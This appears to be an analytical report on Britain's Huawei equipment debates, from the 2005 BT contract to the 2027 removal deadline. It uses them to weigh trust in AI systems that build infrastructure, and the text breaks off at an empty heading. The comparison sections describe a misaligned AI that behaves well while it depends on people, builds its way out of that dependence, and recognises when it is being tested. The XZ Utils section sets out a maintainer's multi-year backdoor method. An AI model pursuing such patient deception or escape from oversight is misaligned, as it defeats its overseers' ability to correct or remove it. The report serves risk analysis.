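# The Huawei Network Equipment Debates and the Question of Trusting AI-Built Infrastructure

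## A cheap, capable supplier and the question of trust

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. From the early 2000s, phone companies in Britain and many other countries built parts of their networks from its products, which were capable and cheap. Western governments worried that the Chinese state might use the equipment to spy on those networks or shut them down, and argued for about fifteen years over what to do. Britain allowed the equipment into its networks and had a special laboratory inspect it. In 2020 the government ordered its removal from the country's 5G mobile networks, although the British authorities had not shown that Huawei had sabotaged anything.

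Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. AI systems already write software, and they may come to design and build factories, robots and power systems. Such a system might do good work and behave well for years while nobody knows what it would do once people relied on what it had built. This report uses "helpful builder" to mean a supplier, human or AI, that has been useful and well behaved so far but whose later intentions are unknown. Britain's handling of Huawei is a long and unusually public attempt to judge such a supplier.

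### What a network vendor supplies

A phone company, or operator, buys most of its equipment from vendors. By 2019, three of them (Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia) dominated the world market, according to the *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport, 2019). The access network connects users. In a mobile network it consists of the masts and their radios, and in a fixed network it consists of the lines and electronics between homes and the local exchange or street cabinet. Transport and transmission equipment carries the traffic onward. The core checks who each user is and routes all calls and data. Separate management software handles billing and monitors the network.

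A hostile supplier could do far more harm in some parts of a network than in others. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised the department that the most critical functions are in the core, because whoever controls the core can affect the whole network and the privacy of everyone on it. It ranked the access network next, and the equipment that moves data along a fibre below that.

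A network vendor keeps a good deal of influence over its equipment after selling it. The equipment runs on software that the vendor updates for years to fix flaws and add features, and each update is a chance to change what the equipment does. Vendors may also log in remotely to fix faults, or run part of a network under contract. The NCSC rated the risk of disruption or data theft through this kind of access as high. It rated the risk of a backdoor as only moderate, though for Huawei that rating would also have been high without the inspection already in place. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone adds on purpose and can disguise as an ordinary mistake. Customers can also lose the support that keeps their networks working if the vendor goes bankrupt or sanctions cut it off from parts.

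### How Huawei entered British networks

In 2003 BT, the privatised company that still ran much of Britain's telephone system, invited bids for its 21st Century Network, a £10 billion project to move all its traffic onto internet technology. It talked to more than 300 potential suppliers over two years and named eight winners on 28 April 2005 (BT 2005). Huawei won a share of two of the project's five parts. It was chosen alongside Fujitsu for the equipment linking BT's existing access lines to the new network, and alongside Ciena for the optical transmission electronics. BT chose Cisco and Lucent for the core routers. It expected the programme to save it around £1 billion a year.

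How far Huawei won on price is hard to establish. Light Reading's *BT's 21CN Deals*, a trade report, described the competition for the transmission work as brutal and the resulting business as low-margin. The British manufacturer Marconi, which drew about a quarter of its business from BT, won nothing, and its shares fell 40 per cent. Marconi hinted to the press that it had lost on price rather than quality, the Birmingham Post reported. BT told Tech Monitor that Marconi could not meet all of its criteria. Both accounts may be true, though each comes from an interested party.

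Huawei also benefited from Chinese subsidies, state research funding and a large home market with barriers against foreign suppliers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport. By 2018 the company had about 35 per cent of the British market for 4G access equipment, more than any other vendor, and about 45 per cent of the market for full-fibre access. The department saw a danger in operators pushing vendors to undercut each other on price. A vendor under that pressure has to save money somewhere, and buyers can hardly tell whether it has saved on security.

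### The committee's verdict in 2013

BT had told the government about Huawei's interest at the start, in 2003, but officials told no minister of the security concerns until January 2006, a month after BT signed the contract. The delay became public in 2013, when the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the British intelligence agencies, reported it in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure*.

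The officials first said that the government had no legal means of blocking the deal, so ministers had nothing to decide. The Cabinet Office later conceded that the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave the government that power. Officials had judged that using it might damage trade and diplomacy and expose the government to a compensation claim from BT for hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2004 they reminded BT of its legal duties and left the choice to the company. In March 2005 a government security body advised service providers not to use any equipment from an untrusted supplier. BT awarded the contract that December.

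The committee said it was "shocked". It objected that officials had settled a question of national security as if it were only a purchasing decision for BT. It did not recommend removing Huawei, because almost every manufacturer made or bought parts in China, so a ban on Chinese companies would have protected less than it appeared to. The committee also asked what the government would do if it detected an attack through Huawei equipment. The Cabinet Office replied that it could press operators to end their contracts if it had firm evidence that China was responsible, an option the committee called "feeble at best".

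### The evaluation centre and its Oversight Board

BT and GCHQ had been checking Huawei's equipment together since 2006. As the company won business from other operators, the government wanted similar protection for them, and in February 2010 it proposed an inspection laboratory to Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and security-cleared British specialists, 22 of them by January 2013, did the work.

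Their main task was to examine updates before operators installed them, because GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden in an update. Nobody expected them to find every flaw. The stated aim was to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to about that of using other large manufacturers' equipment.

Huawei's headquarters hesitated to let all of its source code (the form of a program that people write and can read) leave China, and the centre did not receive any of the underlying platform code until March 2012, more than six years after the BT contract. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and two of the five with Huawei equipment did not.

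The Intelligence and Security Committee objected most to the staffing. Its members had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and they were unhappy to learn that the inspectors were Huawei employees. GCHQ argued that employees could see the company's internal database of flaws and had more influence over its engineers than an outside contractor would. The committee accepted that this might produce better engineering, but could not see how the arrangement would protect anyone against flaws that Huawei had put in deliberately. It wanted GCHQ staff to do the inspections instead.

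Kim Darroch, the prime minister's National Security Adviser, then reviewed the centre in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He agreed with GCHQ about who should employ the centre's staff, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for outsiders. As safeguards, he proposed that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new board check each year that the centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters.

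That Oversight Board began work in early 2014 under Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, with a Huawei executive as his deputy and members from government and the operators. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016), the board was still satisfied that HCSEC had met its obligations. From 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", meaning it was less confident that the risks were manageable, and it repeated this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). By the board's count, 2018 was the fifteenth year in which the government had actively managed Huawei's presence, so the management began before any minister knew of the security concerns.

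In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology, and in July the UK Government announced *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). It made the deadline legally binding two years later (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | BT invites bids for its new network and tells officials of Huawei's interest | Intelligence and Security Committee |
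| April 2005 | BT names Huawei a preferred supplier for access and transmission | BT |
| December 2005 | BT awards Huawei the contract | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| January 2006 | Officials first tell a minister of the security concerns | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| January 2007 | BT begins to install the equipment | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| November 2010 | HCSEC opens in Banbury | HCSEC Oversight Board |
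| June 2013 | The parliamentary committee criticises Huawei's entry and the staffing of HCSEC | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| December 2013 | The National Security Adviser recommends an Oversight Board | UK National Security Adviser |
| Early 2014 | The Oversight Board begins work | HCSEC Oversight Board |
| 2018 | The Board reduces its verdict to "limited assurance" | Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport |
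| May 2019 | The United States restricts exports of American technology to Huawei | Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport |
| January 2020 | Britain bars high-risk vendors from the 5G core and caps their share of the access network at 35 per cent | UK Government |
| May 2020 | The United States cuts Huawei off from chips that depend on American technology | UK Government |
| July 2020 | Britain bans purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and orders the removal of the rest | UK Government |
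| 2022 | The government serves legal notices on 35 operators | UK Government |
| End of 2027 | Deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks | UK Government |

### Three questions about one product

GCHQ and the committee were partly talking past each other. GCHQ was describing a way to get better products out of Huawei, while the committee was asking about sabotage. Much of the wider debate had the same trouble, because it ran together three questions:

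- Is the product well made?
- Does it contain something hidden now?
- Could its maker turn it against the owner later?

Engineers can largely determine whether a product is well made by looking for defects, which are unintended flaws, and for the careless habits that produce them. Defects matter whoever made the equipment, since any attacker who finds one can use it. The NCSC reported in 2017 that Russian attackers had exploited design weaknesses to target British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment. But a product's quality is a poor guide to its maker's intentions, since honest and hostile companies alike can write good or bad software.

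Checking equipment for something hidden is harder. An inspection can reveal a backdoor, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists, because the equipment contained over a million lines of code and GCHQ told the committee in 2008 that it was "just impossible" to read that much and be sure of having found everything. Even the vendor might not know about a backdoor, since an intruder in its systems could have planted it.

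A vendor could still turn equipment against its owner later, even if it was sound and clean on the day of inspection. The vendor might send a harmful update the next year, misuse a remote login or withdraw its support, perhaps because its government ordered it to, even against its managers' wishes. Darroch reported in 2013 that all the vulnerabilities found up to then could be explained as genuine mistakes. This gave some reassurance about hidden functions, but almost none about what Huawei might do in 2023.

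### The comparison with AI in four premises

The comparison between Huawei and an AI builder rests on four premises.

1. The builder is useful. Operators chose Huawei for sound commercial reasons, and refusing it had a cost. The same would hold for an AI system that built good power stations cheaply.

2. Its good conduct is compatible with both good and bad intentions. Huawei paid for its own inspection, and a senior vice-president told the United States Congress in 2012 that it would be "immensely foolish" for the company to risk involvement in espionage. An honest company would behave in this way. So would a company that wanted to be inside as many networks as possible before it did any harm.

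3. What it builds becomes hard to remove. The first 5G equipment had to work with the 4G equipment already on the masts, so operators tended to stay with the vendor they had. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* mentions a warning from BT and Vodafone that each would need at least five years to take Huawei out.

4. It keeps knowledge of, or access to, what it built. Huawei wrote the updates and understood its own code better than any customer did. An AI system that had designed a factory and its control software might be the only party that understood them in detail, and people might well ask it to do the maintenance too.

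The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers and users intended, whether or not its behaviour shows it. This doesn't imply that any particular AI system means harm. As long as a misaligned system depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, it has a practical reason to be helpful, because people who become suspicious can switch it off or stop supplying it. Its good behaviour in that period is therefore weak evidence about its aims.

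Unlike another piece of office software, factories, robots and power systems could end an AI system's dependence on people. Suppose the system designs a plant that makes robots, the robots maintain a power station, and the power station supplies the computers on which the system runs. People might inspect every stage, find good work and approve the next one. By the end they would rely on the system for things they could no longer do themselves, while it would need much less from them. Dependence would then give the system less reason to behave well, and removing it would be expensive or impossible. People would therefore have to decide fairly early whether to accept the infrastructure, while the builder still had every reason to behave well.

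## What a record of good conduct and reported incidents can show

Huawei's main defence was its record. It had supplied phone companies around the world for decades, and nobody had publicly proved that it had used its equipment against a customer. How reassuring that is depends on whether a supplier with hostile plans would have behaved any worse over the same years.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

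Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, can put a number on the reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a supplier would turn against it in a crisis. Many years then pass without any proven wrongdoing. If the supplier is trustworthy, the chance of such a clean record might be 0.98, which leaves a little room for a rogue employee or a mistake that looks like sabotage. If the supplier is hostile but patient, it is saving its access for the crisis and has every reason to behave until then, so the chance might be 0.95. The revised probability that the supplier is hostile is:

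(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.095 ÷ 0.977 ≈ 0.097

The clean record has lowered the government's estimate that the supplier is hostile from 10 per cent to about 9.7 per cent. If a hostile supplier would have slipped half the time, through greed or carelessness, 0.50 replaces 0.95 in the calculation and the estimate falls to about 5.4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a clean record is always weak evidence if a hostile supplier would have produced it almost as reliably as an honest one.

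A longer record helps less than one might expect, because a supplier that has decided to wait for a crisis made that decision once, and its good behaviour in the twentieth year is part of the same plan as in the first. Even if every year were a fresh test with the first set of odds, twenty clean years would bring 10 per cent down only to about 5.6 per cent.

Bad conduct can shift the estimate much further. On the first set of numbers, a patient hostile supplier has a 0.05 chance of a bad incident and a trustworthy one has a 0.02 chance, so a single proven incident would raise the probability that the supplier is hostile from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. If the hostile supplier were careless instead, the probability would rise to about 74 per cent. The estimate for Huawei therefore depends heavily on whether each alleged incident happened and whether Huawei was responsible.

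Good conduct is stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the supplier had a lot to gain by betraying its customer. A patient enemy would be waiting for such an opportunity, so a supplier that passes one up is less likely to be an enemy of that kind. Britain and China had no military confrontation while Huawei was in British networks, so Huawei never faced the situation that worried people most.

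Behaviour is also more informative when the supplier believes nobody is watching. For instance, a customer could secretly log what a supplier's engineers do on its network and check whether they stay within their permissions. The test fails if the engineers suspect the logging, and the same problem arises with AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

### Huawei's case from its record

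Huawei claimed on its website, quoted by Bloomberg in 2021, that it had worked for nearly 20 years with more than 500 telecoms providers in 170 countries, connecting more than 3 billion people, without a major cybersecurity incident. It also said it had never installed a backdoor in its 30-year history. In May 2019 its chairman, Liang Hua, offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's.

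Huawei had a commercial reason to keep backdoors out of its equipment. Most of the world's 50 largest operators were its customers, and one proven backdoor could have driven many of them away. In its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, Huawei argued that outsiders tested its products more rigorously than any other vendor's, and it invited governments to examine them. British inspectors found many defects but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

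The best evidence in Huawei's favour came from an American spying operation against it. In 2014, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, which described a National Security Agency (NSA) programme called Shotgiant. The agency broke into Huawei's corporate networks in China to look for links with the Chinese military, and monitored employees' email, including that of the founder, Ren Zhengfei. John Suffolk, Huawei's head of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg that nobody had ever presented any evidence from the operation that Huawei had acted improperly.

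This comes close to observing a supplier that thinks it is alone. The United States was pressing its allies to drop Huawei and would have gained a lot from publishing proof of wrongdoing. It published none, which is more reassuring than another decade of uneventful service would be. Still, intelligence agencies often keep what they find secret to protect their sources. And if Beijing meant to call on Huawei only in a future crisis, the emails might have contained no sign of it.

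Huawei's offer to sign no-spy agreements adds very little to this record, because the harm would be done by the time a government could prove a breach.

### The African Union headquarters

Since 2018, journalists and officials have made several allegations against Huawei. Each might describe a defect, a backdoor, or misuse, which here means using legitimate access for a purpose the customer had not allowed. In each case, either the vendor or an intruder might have been responsible.

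In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2am for five years. The Chinese government had paid for the $200 million building, which opened in 2012. Le Monde's sources, unnamed people inside the organisation, said that a computer scientist there had noticed the traffic in January 2017, and that security experts had then found microphones in the desks and walls. The African Union bought new servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them. A few days after Le Monde's report, the Financial Times said it had confirmed the story itself, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019).

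Six months later, Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute brought Huawei into the discussion. She pointed out in The Strategist's *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018) that Huawei had been the building's main computing supplier. She didn't claim that the company was complicit, but found it hard to see how it could have missed such a large theft for about 1,825 days in a row.

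DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) recounts that China's government denied the allegations and a Chinese official called the story preposterous. Africanews (2018) reported that Moussa Faki Mahamat, head of the African Union Commission, told reporters the allegations were false. He spoke beside the Chinese foreign minister. Huawei replied that the African Union's own staff ran the equipment and that Huawei had no access to the data.

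Huawei's accounts of what it had supplied are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson told the BBC that the data centre facilities had no storage or data transfer functions. Huawei later said it had provided storage equipment and servers, among other things, but maintained that they did not hold core business data. In its marketing, it had boasted of deploying "all computing and storage resources" in the central data centre.

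Somebody probably stole data from the African Union's headquarters, because the organisation is unlikely to have replaced its servers without a reason, but nobody has published how. Charles Clancy, a former NSA researcher, told the United States Congress that the Chinese military could have installed its own tools without Huawei's knowledge. CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* reports that in 2020 investigators found that a hacking group allegedly based in China had been taking footage from the building's security cameras. It is unclear whether the two thefts are connected. There is too little public evidence to classify Huawei's part as a defect, misuse or a backdoor. The African Union signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2019, which a Huawei vice-president presented as a sign of continued confidence, Africanews (2019) reported.

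### Vodafone's routers in Italy

The Vodafone case is better documented. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported on Vodafone's internal security papers from 2009 and 2011, in an article TechCentral also carried. Vodafone began buying Huawei home internet routers for Italy in 2008, and by October 2009 its staff had listed 26 open bugs in them, six critical. The most worrying was a telnet service, an old way to control a device remotely, which Vodafone did not allow and described as a backdoor.

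In early 2011 Vodafone asked Huawei to remove the service. Huawei said it had fixed the problem, but Vodafone retested the routers and could still start the service. Huawei then refused to remove it completely, saying the factory needed it to configure and test each router, and offered to disable it afterwards. Bryan Littlefair, Vodafone's chief information security officer, wrote that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried to hide it, and was now refusing to remove it.

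Vodafone was much milder in public. It confirmed the flaws but told reporters that it had no evidence of stolen data and that Huawei had fixed the flaws in 2011 and 2012. Mobile Europe reported that both companies denied these were hidden backdoors for spying. In Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, Huawei described the service as a maintenance function "common across the industry". But unnamed people involved in the talks told Bloomberg that some flaws lasted beyond 2012 and also affected Vodafone's businesses in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal.

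Stefano Zanero, a computer security specialist at the Politecnico di Milano, said that the flaws had "all the characteristics of backdoors", including that they were deniable and tended to return in later versions. He also said that there is no specific way to tell a backdoor from a mistake. Huawei's engineers included the telnet service on purpose, but the factory explanation is plausible and nobody has reported anyone using the service to spy. The service is best described as a serious defect that Huawei handled badly.

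The false assurance is more informative than the flaw. Huawei told a customer it had fixed a problem when it hadn't, perhaps expecting that the customer wouldn't check. A careless or overstretched company might do the same, so this is weak evidence of sabotage. But it weakens Huawei's argument that customers could rely on what it told them. Vodafone kept buying from Huawei anyway because the prices were competitive, according to the people Bloomberg spoke to.

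### The American claim about police wiretaps

Most countries require phone networks to include a lawful interception function, which copies a suspect's calls for the police. In February 2020, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had been able to secretly use this function in networks around the world for more than a decade. The United States had kept the intelligence highly classified until late 2019, when it gave details to allies, apparently including Britain and Germany, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*.

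The Register's *Uncle Sam* (2020) reported that the officials would not say whether they had ever seen Huawei use the access. Robert O'Brien, the American national security adviser, repeated the claim at a public forum without offering evidence, SecurityWeek reported. Huawei answered that every vendor had to build the function to the same international standards, that only the operator's vetted employees could run it, and that Huawei could not enter a network covertly.

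Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, focused on a remark in the same article by an unnamed Huawei official, who called such access "extremely implausible" and added that an operator would discover it immediately. Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, reasoned that nobody can discover something that cannot happen, so the official had conceded that it was possible. This argument relies heavily on one loose quotation, especially as the company's formal statement called unauthorised access impossible. Lin's other point is stronger. If safety depends on the operator noticing, the operator has to watch constantly, and few organisations manage that for years.

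The American claim describes an ability to commit misuse but includes no instance of it. It provides almost no evidence about Huawei's intentions, because an honest vendor that maintained the same equipment might have the same ability.

### KPN and the missing logs

A Dutch case shows how little an operator may see. In 2009 KPN, the former Dutch state phone company, was considering handing management of its Chinese equipment to Huawei, and asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risk. The newspaper de Volkskrant obtained Capgemini's confidential 2010 report and published its contents in April 2021.

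Six Huawei technicians at KPN's headquarters managed equipment in the core of its mobile network, which had 6.5 million subscribers, including the Dutch government. Capgemini concluded that Huawei staff, both there and in China, could listen to calls without KPN's permission or control, and that they knew which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping. This broke Huawei's agreements with KPN, according to Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks*.

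Capgemini could not tell whether Huawei had eavesdropped on anyone, because KPN kept no record of eavesdropping and the software was entirely in Chinese. KPN kept Capgemini's report secret. In it, Capgemini warned that KPN's mobile business would be in serious danger if people learned what the Chinese government could do, according to NL Times' *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021).

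After the newspaper's article, KPN said that no supplier had uncontrolled access to its systems or could eavesdrop on its customers. According to Computable, KPN had started an improvement plan as soon as it received the report, had dropped the outsourcing idea, and had never found that Huawei had stolen customer data. Huawei denied any involvement in spying.

Officials gave a similar account of Telfort, a KPN subsidiary whose customer and billing system Huawei had supplied for about a quarter of what its rivals charged. In written answers published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the government acknowledged poor logging and monitoring. Huawei had access for routine maintenance, and ministers did not know whether anyone had used that access to take data. Most of the recommended improvements concerned Hewlett-Packard, the main contractor. In a question in the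 same papers, a member of parliament mentioned that intelligence officers and KPN specialists had reportedly found a hidden route to customer data in 2019, one that only Huawei could use.

Capgemini found that Huawei's staff went beyond the access KPN had agreed to, which is misuse in a limited sense, but eavesdropping remains unproven. For a time, Huawei's engineers had real power over the network and good reason to think that nobody was watching. We could have learned a lot about the company from their behaviour if KPN had recorded it. KPN says it never found any theft, but that means little for a period when it wasn't keeping the records in which a theft would appear.

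### The Australian software update

The most serious allegation concerns an event in 2012 that stayed secret until December 2021, when Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence officials had traced suspicious traffic to Huawei equipment in a major phone company's network. According to the report, a Huawei software update contained malicious code that recorded the communications passing through the equipment, sent them to China, and deleted itself after a few days. The Australian agencies concluded that Chinese intelligence had recruited or planted people among the Huawei technicians who maintained the network, and that these people had installed the update.

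Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed receiving briefings about the breach, and seven described the evidence in detail. Investigators had recovered only fragments of the code and had reconstructed the rest from informants and intercepted conversations. Six of the officials said American agencies had confirmed a similar attack in the United States that year, but would not elaborate. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior official at the American defence department, confirmed the Australian intrusion on the record, though she had learned of it only after leaving government.

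Two of the former officials and executives whom Bloomberg interviewed had heard that the network belonged to Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile operator. Optus and TPG, the other large operator with Huawei equipment, both said they knew of no such incident. Australia's cybersecurity agency would not discuss it. In its statement on the article, Huawei complained that Bloomberg had relied on politicians and former officials and had cited no independent technical experts. It said its software packages had protections against tampering and its service engineers could not see or compile the source code.

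If the account is true, this was a backdoor delivered in an update, where GCHQ had expected malicious code to be. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew about it. The incident would therefore be strong evidence against the safety of Huawei equipment, but it would not show what the company's managers intended. Their intentions would probably matter little to an operator whose calls went to Beijing.

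Two dozen officials are unlikely to have invented the briefings. But they were mostly repeating what Australian and American agencies had told them, so their accounts should not be counted as separate observations. Outsiders cannot examine the code, and the agencies belonged to governments that wanted to keep Huawei out.

Two lesser reports involve other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents in at least two cases. ITWeb Africa's *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa* records that the company rejected allegations about its work in Algeria, Uganda and Zambia. If the newspaper was right, the governments that bought the equipment asked for this abuse of their citizens, so it doesn't show Huawei acting against a customer. Capacity's *Australia slams Huawei for 'security vulnerabilities' in PNG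 data centre* (2020) describes a report that a data centre Huawei built in Papua New Guinea had outdated encryption and poor firewall settings. Nobody has shown that these defects were deliberate.

### Other suppliers by the same standard

The clearest proven case of a hostile supplier is a Western one, the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

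Customers had suspicions. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but the company denied everything and many governments kept buying from it. Its record looked good to most customers for decades, though it was betraying them throughout. A supplier that was only waiting for a crisis would have had even less to hide. So the 0.95 in the Bayesian example is not far-fetched, at least for a supplier that a capable intelligence service controls.

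American agencies have also tampered with the products of companies that had not agreed to it. Documents from the Snowden leak, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, described how NSA staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers, installed hidden surveillance tools, and resealed the boxes. One photograph showed staff opening a Cisco package. Cisco denied any part in it, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. These backdoors in American equipment are evidence about the NSA and tell us little about Cisco. In an operation called Shotgiant, the NSA also looked for ways to exploit Huawei's products in countries such as Iran and Pakistan, so even a real backdoor in a Huawei network might not be Chinese.

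The Athens wiretapping shows that intruders can turn the police interception function that worried the Americans in 2020 against an operator. In 2004 intruders installed hidden software on telephone exchanges that Ericsson, a Swedish company, had supplied to Vodafone Greece. The software switched on the exchanges' built-in interception function and copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the management software that would have logged such taps. Ericsson discovered the intrusion in early 2005 while investigating a fault that was stopping some text messages. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence.

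The intruders had planted a backdoor to misuse a legitimate function, and few people concluded that Ericsson was a hostile company. The same caution should apply to Huawei in the African Union case, where the evidence that the vendor was involved is no better. The Ericsson case also shows that buying from a trusted vendor doesn't keep a capable intruder out, as Chinese hackers showed again when they broke into American phone networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign.

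### A contributor who waited: XZ Utils

Crypto AG worked against its customers for almost the whole time it served them. A newcomer to XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux, did useful work for more than two years and only then inserted a backdoor. Lasse Collin, the program's main developer, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) could reconstruct the newcomer's work almost day by day because it took place in public code and mailing lists.

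Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch in October 2021. More followed, and they look harmless even in retrospect. In April 2022 other people began to complain on the mailing list. One, calling himself Jigar Kumar, protested that the project was neglecting Jia Tan's patches and needed a new maintainer. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Someone using the name Dennis Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, but that Collin should consider passing the project on. Neither Kumar nor Ens left any other trace on the internet, and the attacker probably invented both.

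The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly and, as The Intercept (2024) noted, no longer needed anyone's approval. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time, and two days later changed the settings of an automated bug-finding service so that its reports would go to Jia Tan.

The technical groundwork began that June, when a new contributor, "Hans Jansen", proposed a change that would make part of the program run faster. The change also created the hook that the backdoor would later use. In July Jia Tan switched the feature off in the automated bug tests, claiming that it was incompatible with them. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled.

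The attack came in February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code in a few files that appeared to be test data. The project had always kept such files, and reviewers had no readable source to compare them with. A day later Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The download package contained an altered script that was missing from the public source code. When Linux developers built XZ from that package, the script extracted the hidden code and added it. On several widely used versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in remotely also loaded part of XZ. Anyone with the attacker's key could then run any command on such a machine without logging in.

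Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora, and Debian adopted it for testing. But another programmer had proposed an unrelated cleanup of Linux that would have disabled the attack, and a standard testing tool started to report errors at the point where the backdoor began. Jia Tan gave a false explanation for the errors and published a corrected backdoor on 9 March. "Hans Jansen" reappeared to urge Debian to adopt it.

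Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the code on 28 March while trying to find out why remote logins on his test machines had become about half a second slower. He warned Debian that day and the public the next. Freund told the developers, in a message that TechTarget quoted, that the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

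In January 2024, Jia Tan's record would have satisfied almost anyone. The useful work in that record also gave the attacker the access needed to tamper with the software. Duo quoted Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the security company Socket, as saying that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this". Checks meant to keep outsiders from tampering with software did not protect it from its own maintainer.

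Some of Jia Tan's conduct did differ from an ordinary volunteer's. Redirecting the bug reports, weakening an automated test and taking over the website each gave Jia Tan more control or made the work harder for others to check. Any one of these steps could have been innocent, since open-source maintainers often do such things. Together they were better evidence of intent than two years of decent patches, but nobody was considering them together at the time.

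The XZ Utils case shows that a patient saboteur can exist, but one case is almost no evidence of how common they are. The great majority of people who contribute to free software for two years are presumably just helping. When exposed, the XZ attacker, Jia Tan, lost only a false name and some years of work, while Huawei would have lost a worldwide business. Even a hostile Huawei would therefore have had good reason to save its access for something far more valuable than routine spying, such as disabling a network in wartime.

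## What inspectors found in Huawei's code

A supplier that intends harm may wait before acting, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. The British authorities therefore also had HCSEC, the laboratory in Banbury, read Huawei's source code and test its products by attacking them.

### How the centre worked

Huawei owned and paid for HCSEC, but the NCSC had the final say over what HCSEC examined. HCSEC had 30 staff in 2016, 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of 2020. All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, and recruits worked under escort for about six months until they received it.

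Few people had both the skills and a background that would pass the vetting. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that HCSEC received 359 applications between April and December 2015 and recruited eight of the applicants. In 2017, three people had to leave because they failed the vetting after starting work, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

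Huawei and GCHQ shared control over the appointment of a new director, who was to start in March 2015. Huawei wrote the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and they picked three candidates together. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired an interview panel that included Huawei's head of cybersecurity. The panel chose David Pollington, who came from Microsoft, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

Each year the operators, HCSEC and the NCSC agreed a programme of work, which the NCSC signed off. They gave priority to equipment that an attacker could reach most easily and where a flaw would do the most damage, so a lot of the effort went into mobile masts and their controllers. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

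HCSEC carried out two kinds of examination. In a product evaluation, staff tested one piece of equipment on its own, without knowing how an operator would use it. They sent it many malformed messages to see whether it failed, compared its security settings with those Huawei had declared, and ran tools that searched the source code for common mistakes. In a solution evaluation, they rebuilt part of an operator's network in the laboratory, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to break into it. Solution evaluations took much longer, and in 2018 HCSEC completed only 3 of them, compared with 39 product evaluations.

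HCSEC sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so that Huawei could repair the flaws. Because details of an unrepaired flaw could help someone break into a network, HCSEC could delay giving them to Huawei when the flaw was important enough to affect the whole country, and it did so in 2019.

Neither HCSEC nor the Oversight Board could stop an operator from buying anything. One operator installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems with HCSEC's evaluation of it, on the understanding that it would later move to a version HCSEC could examine. By the time of the Board's 2018 report, the operator still had not moved.

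### Checking the inspectors

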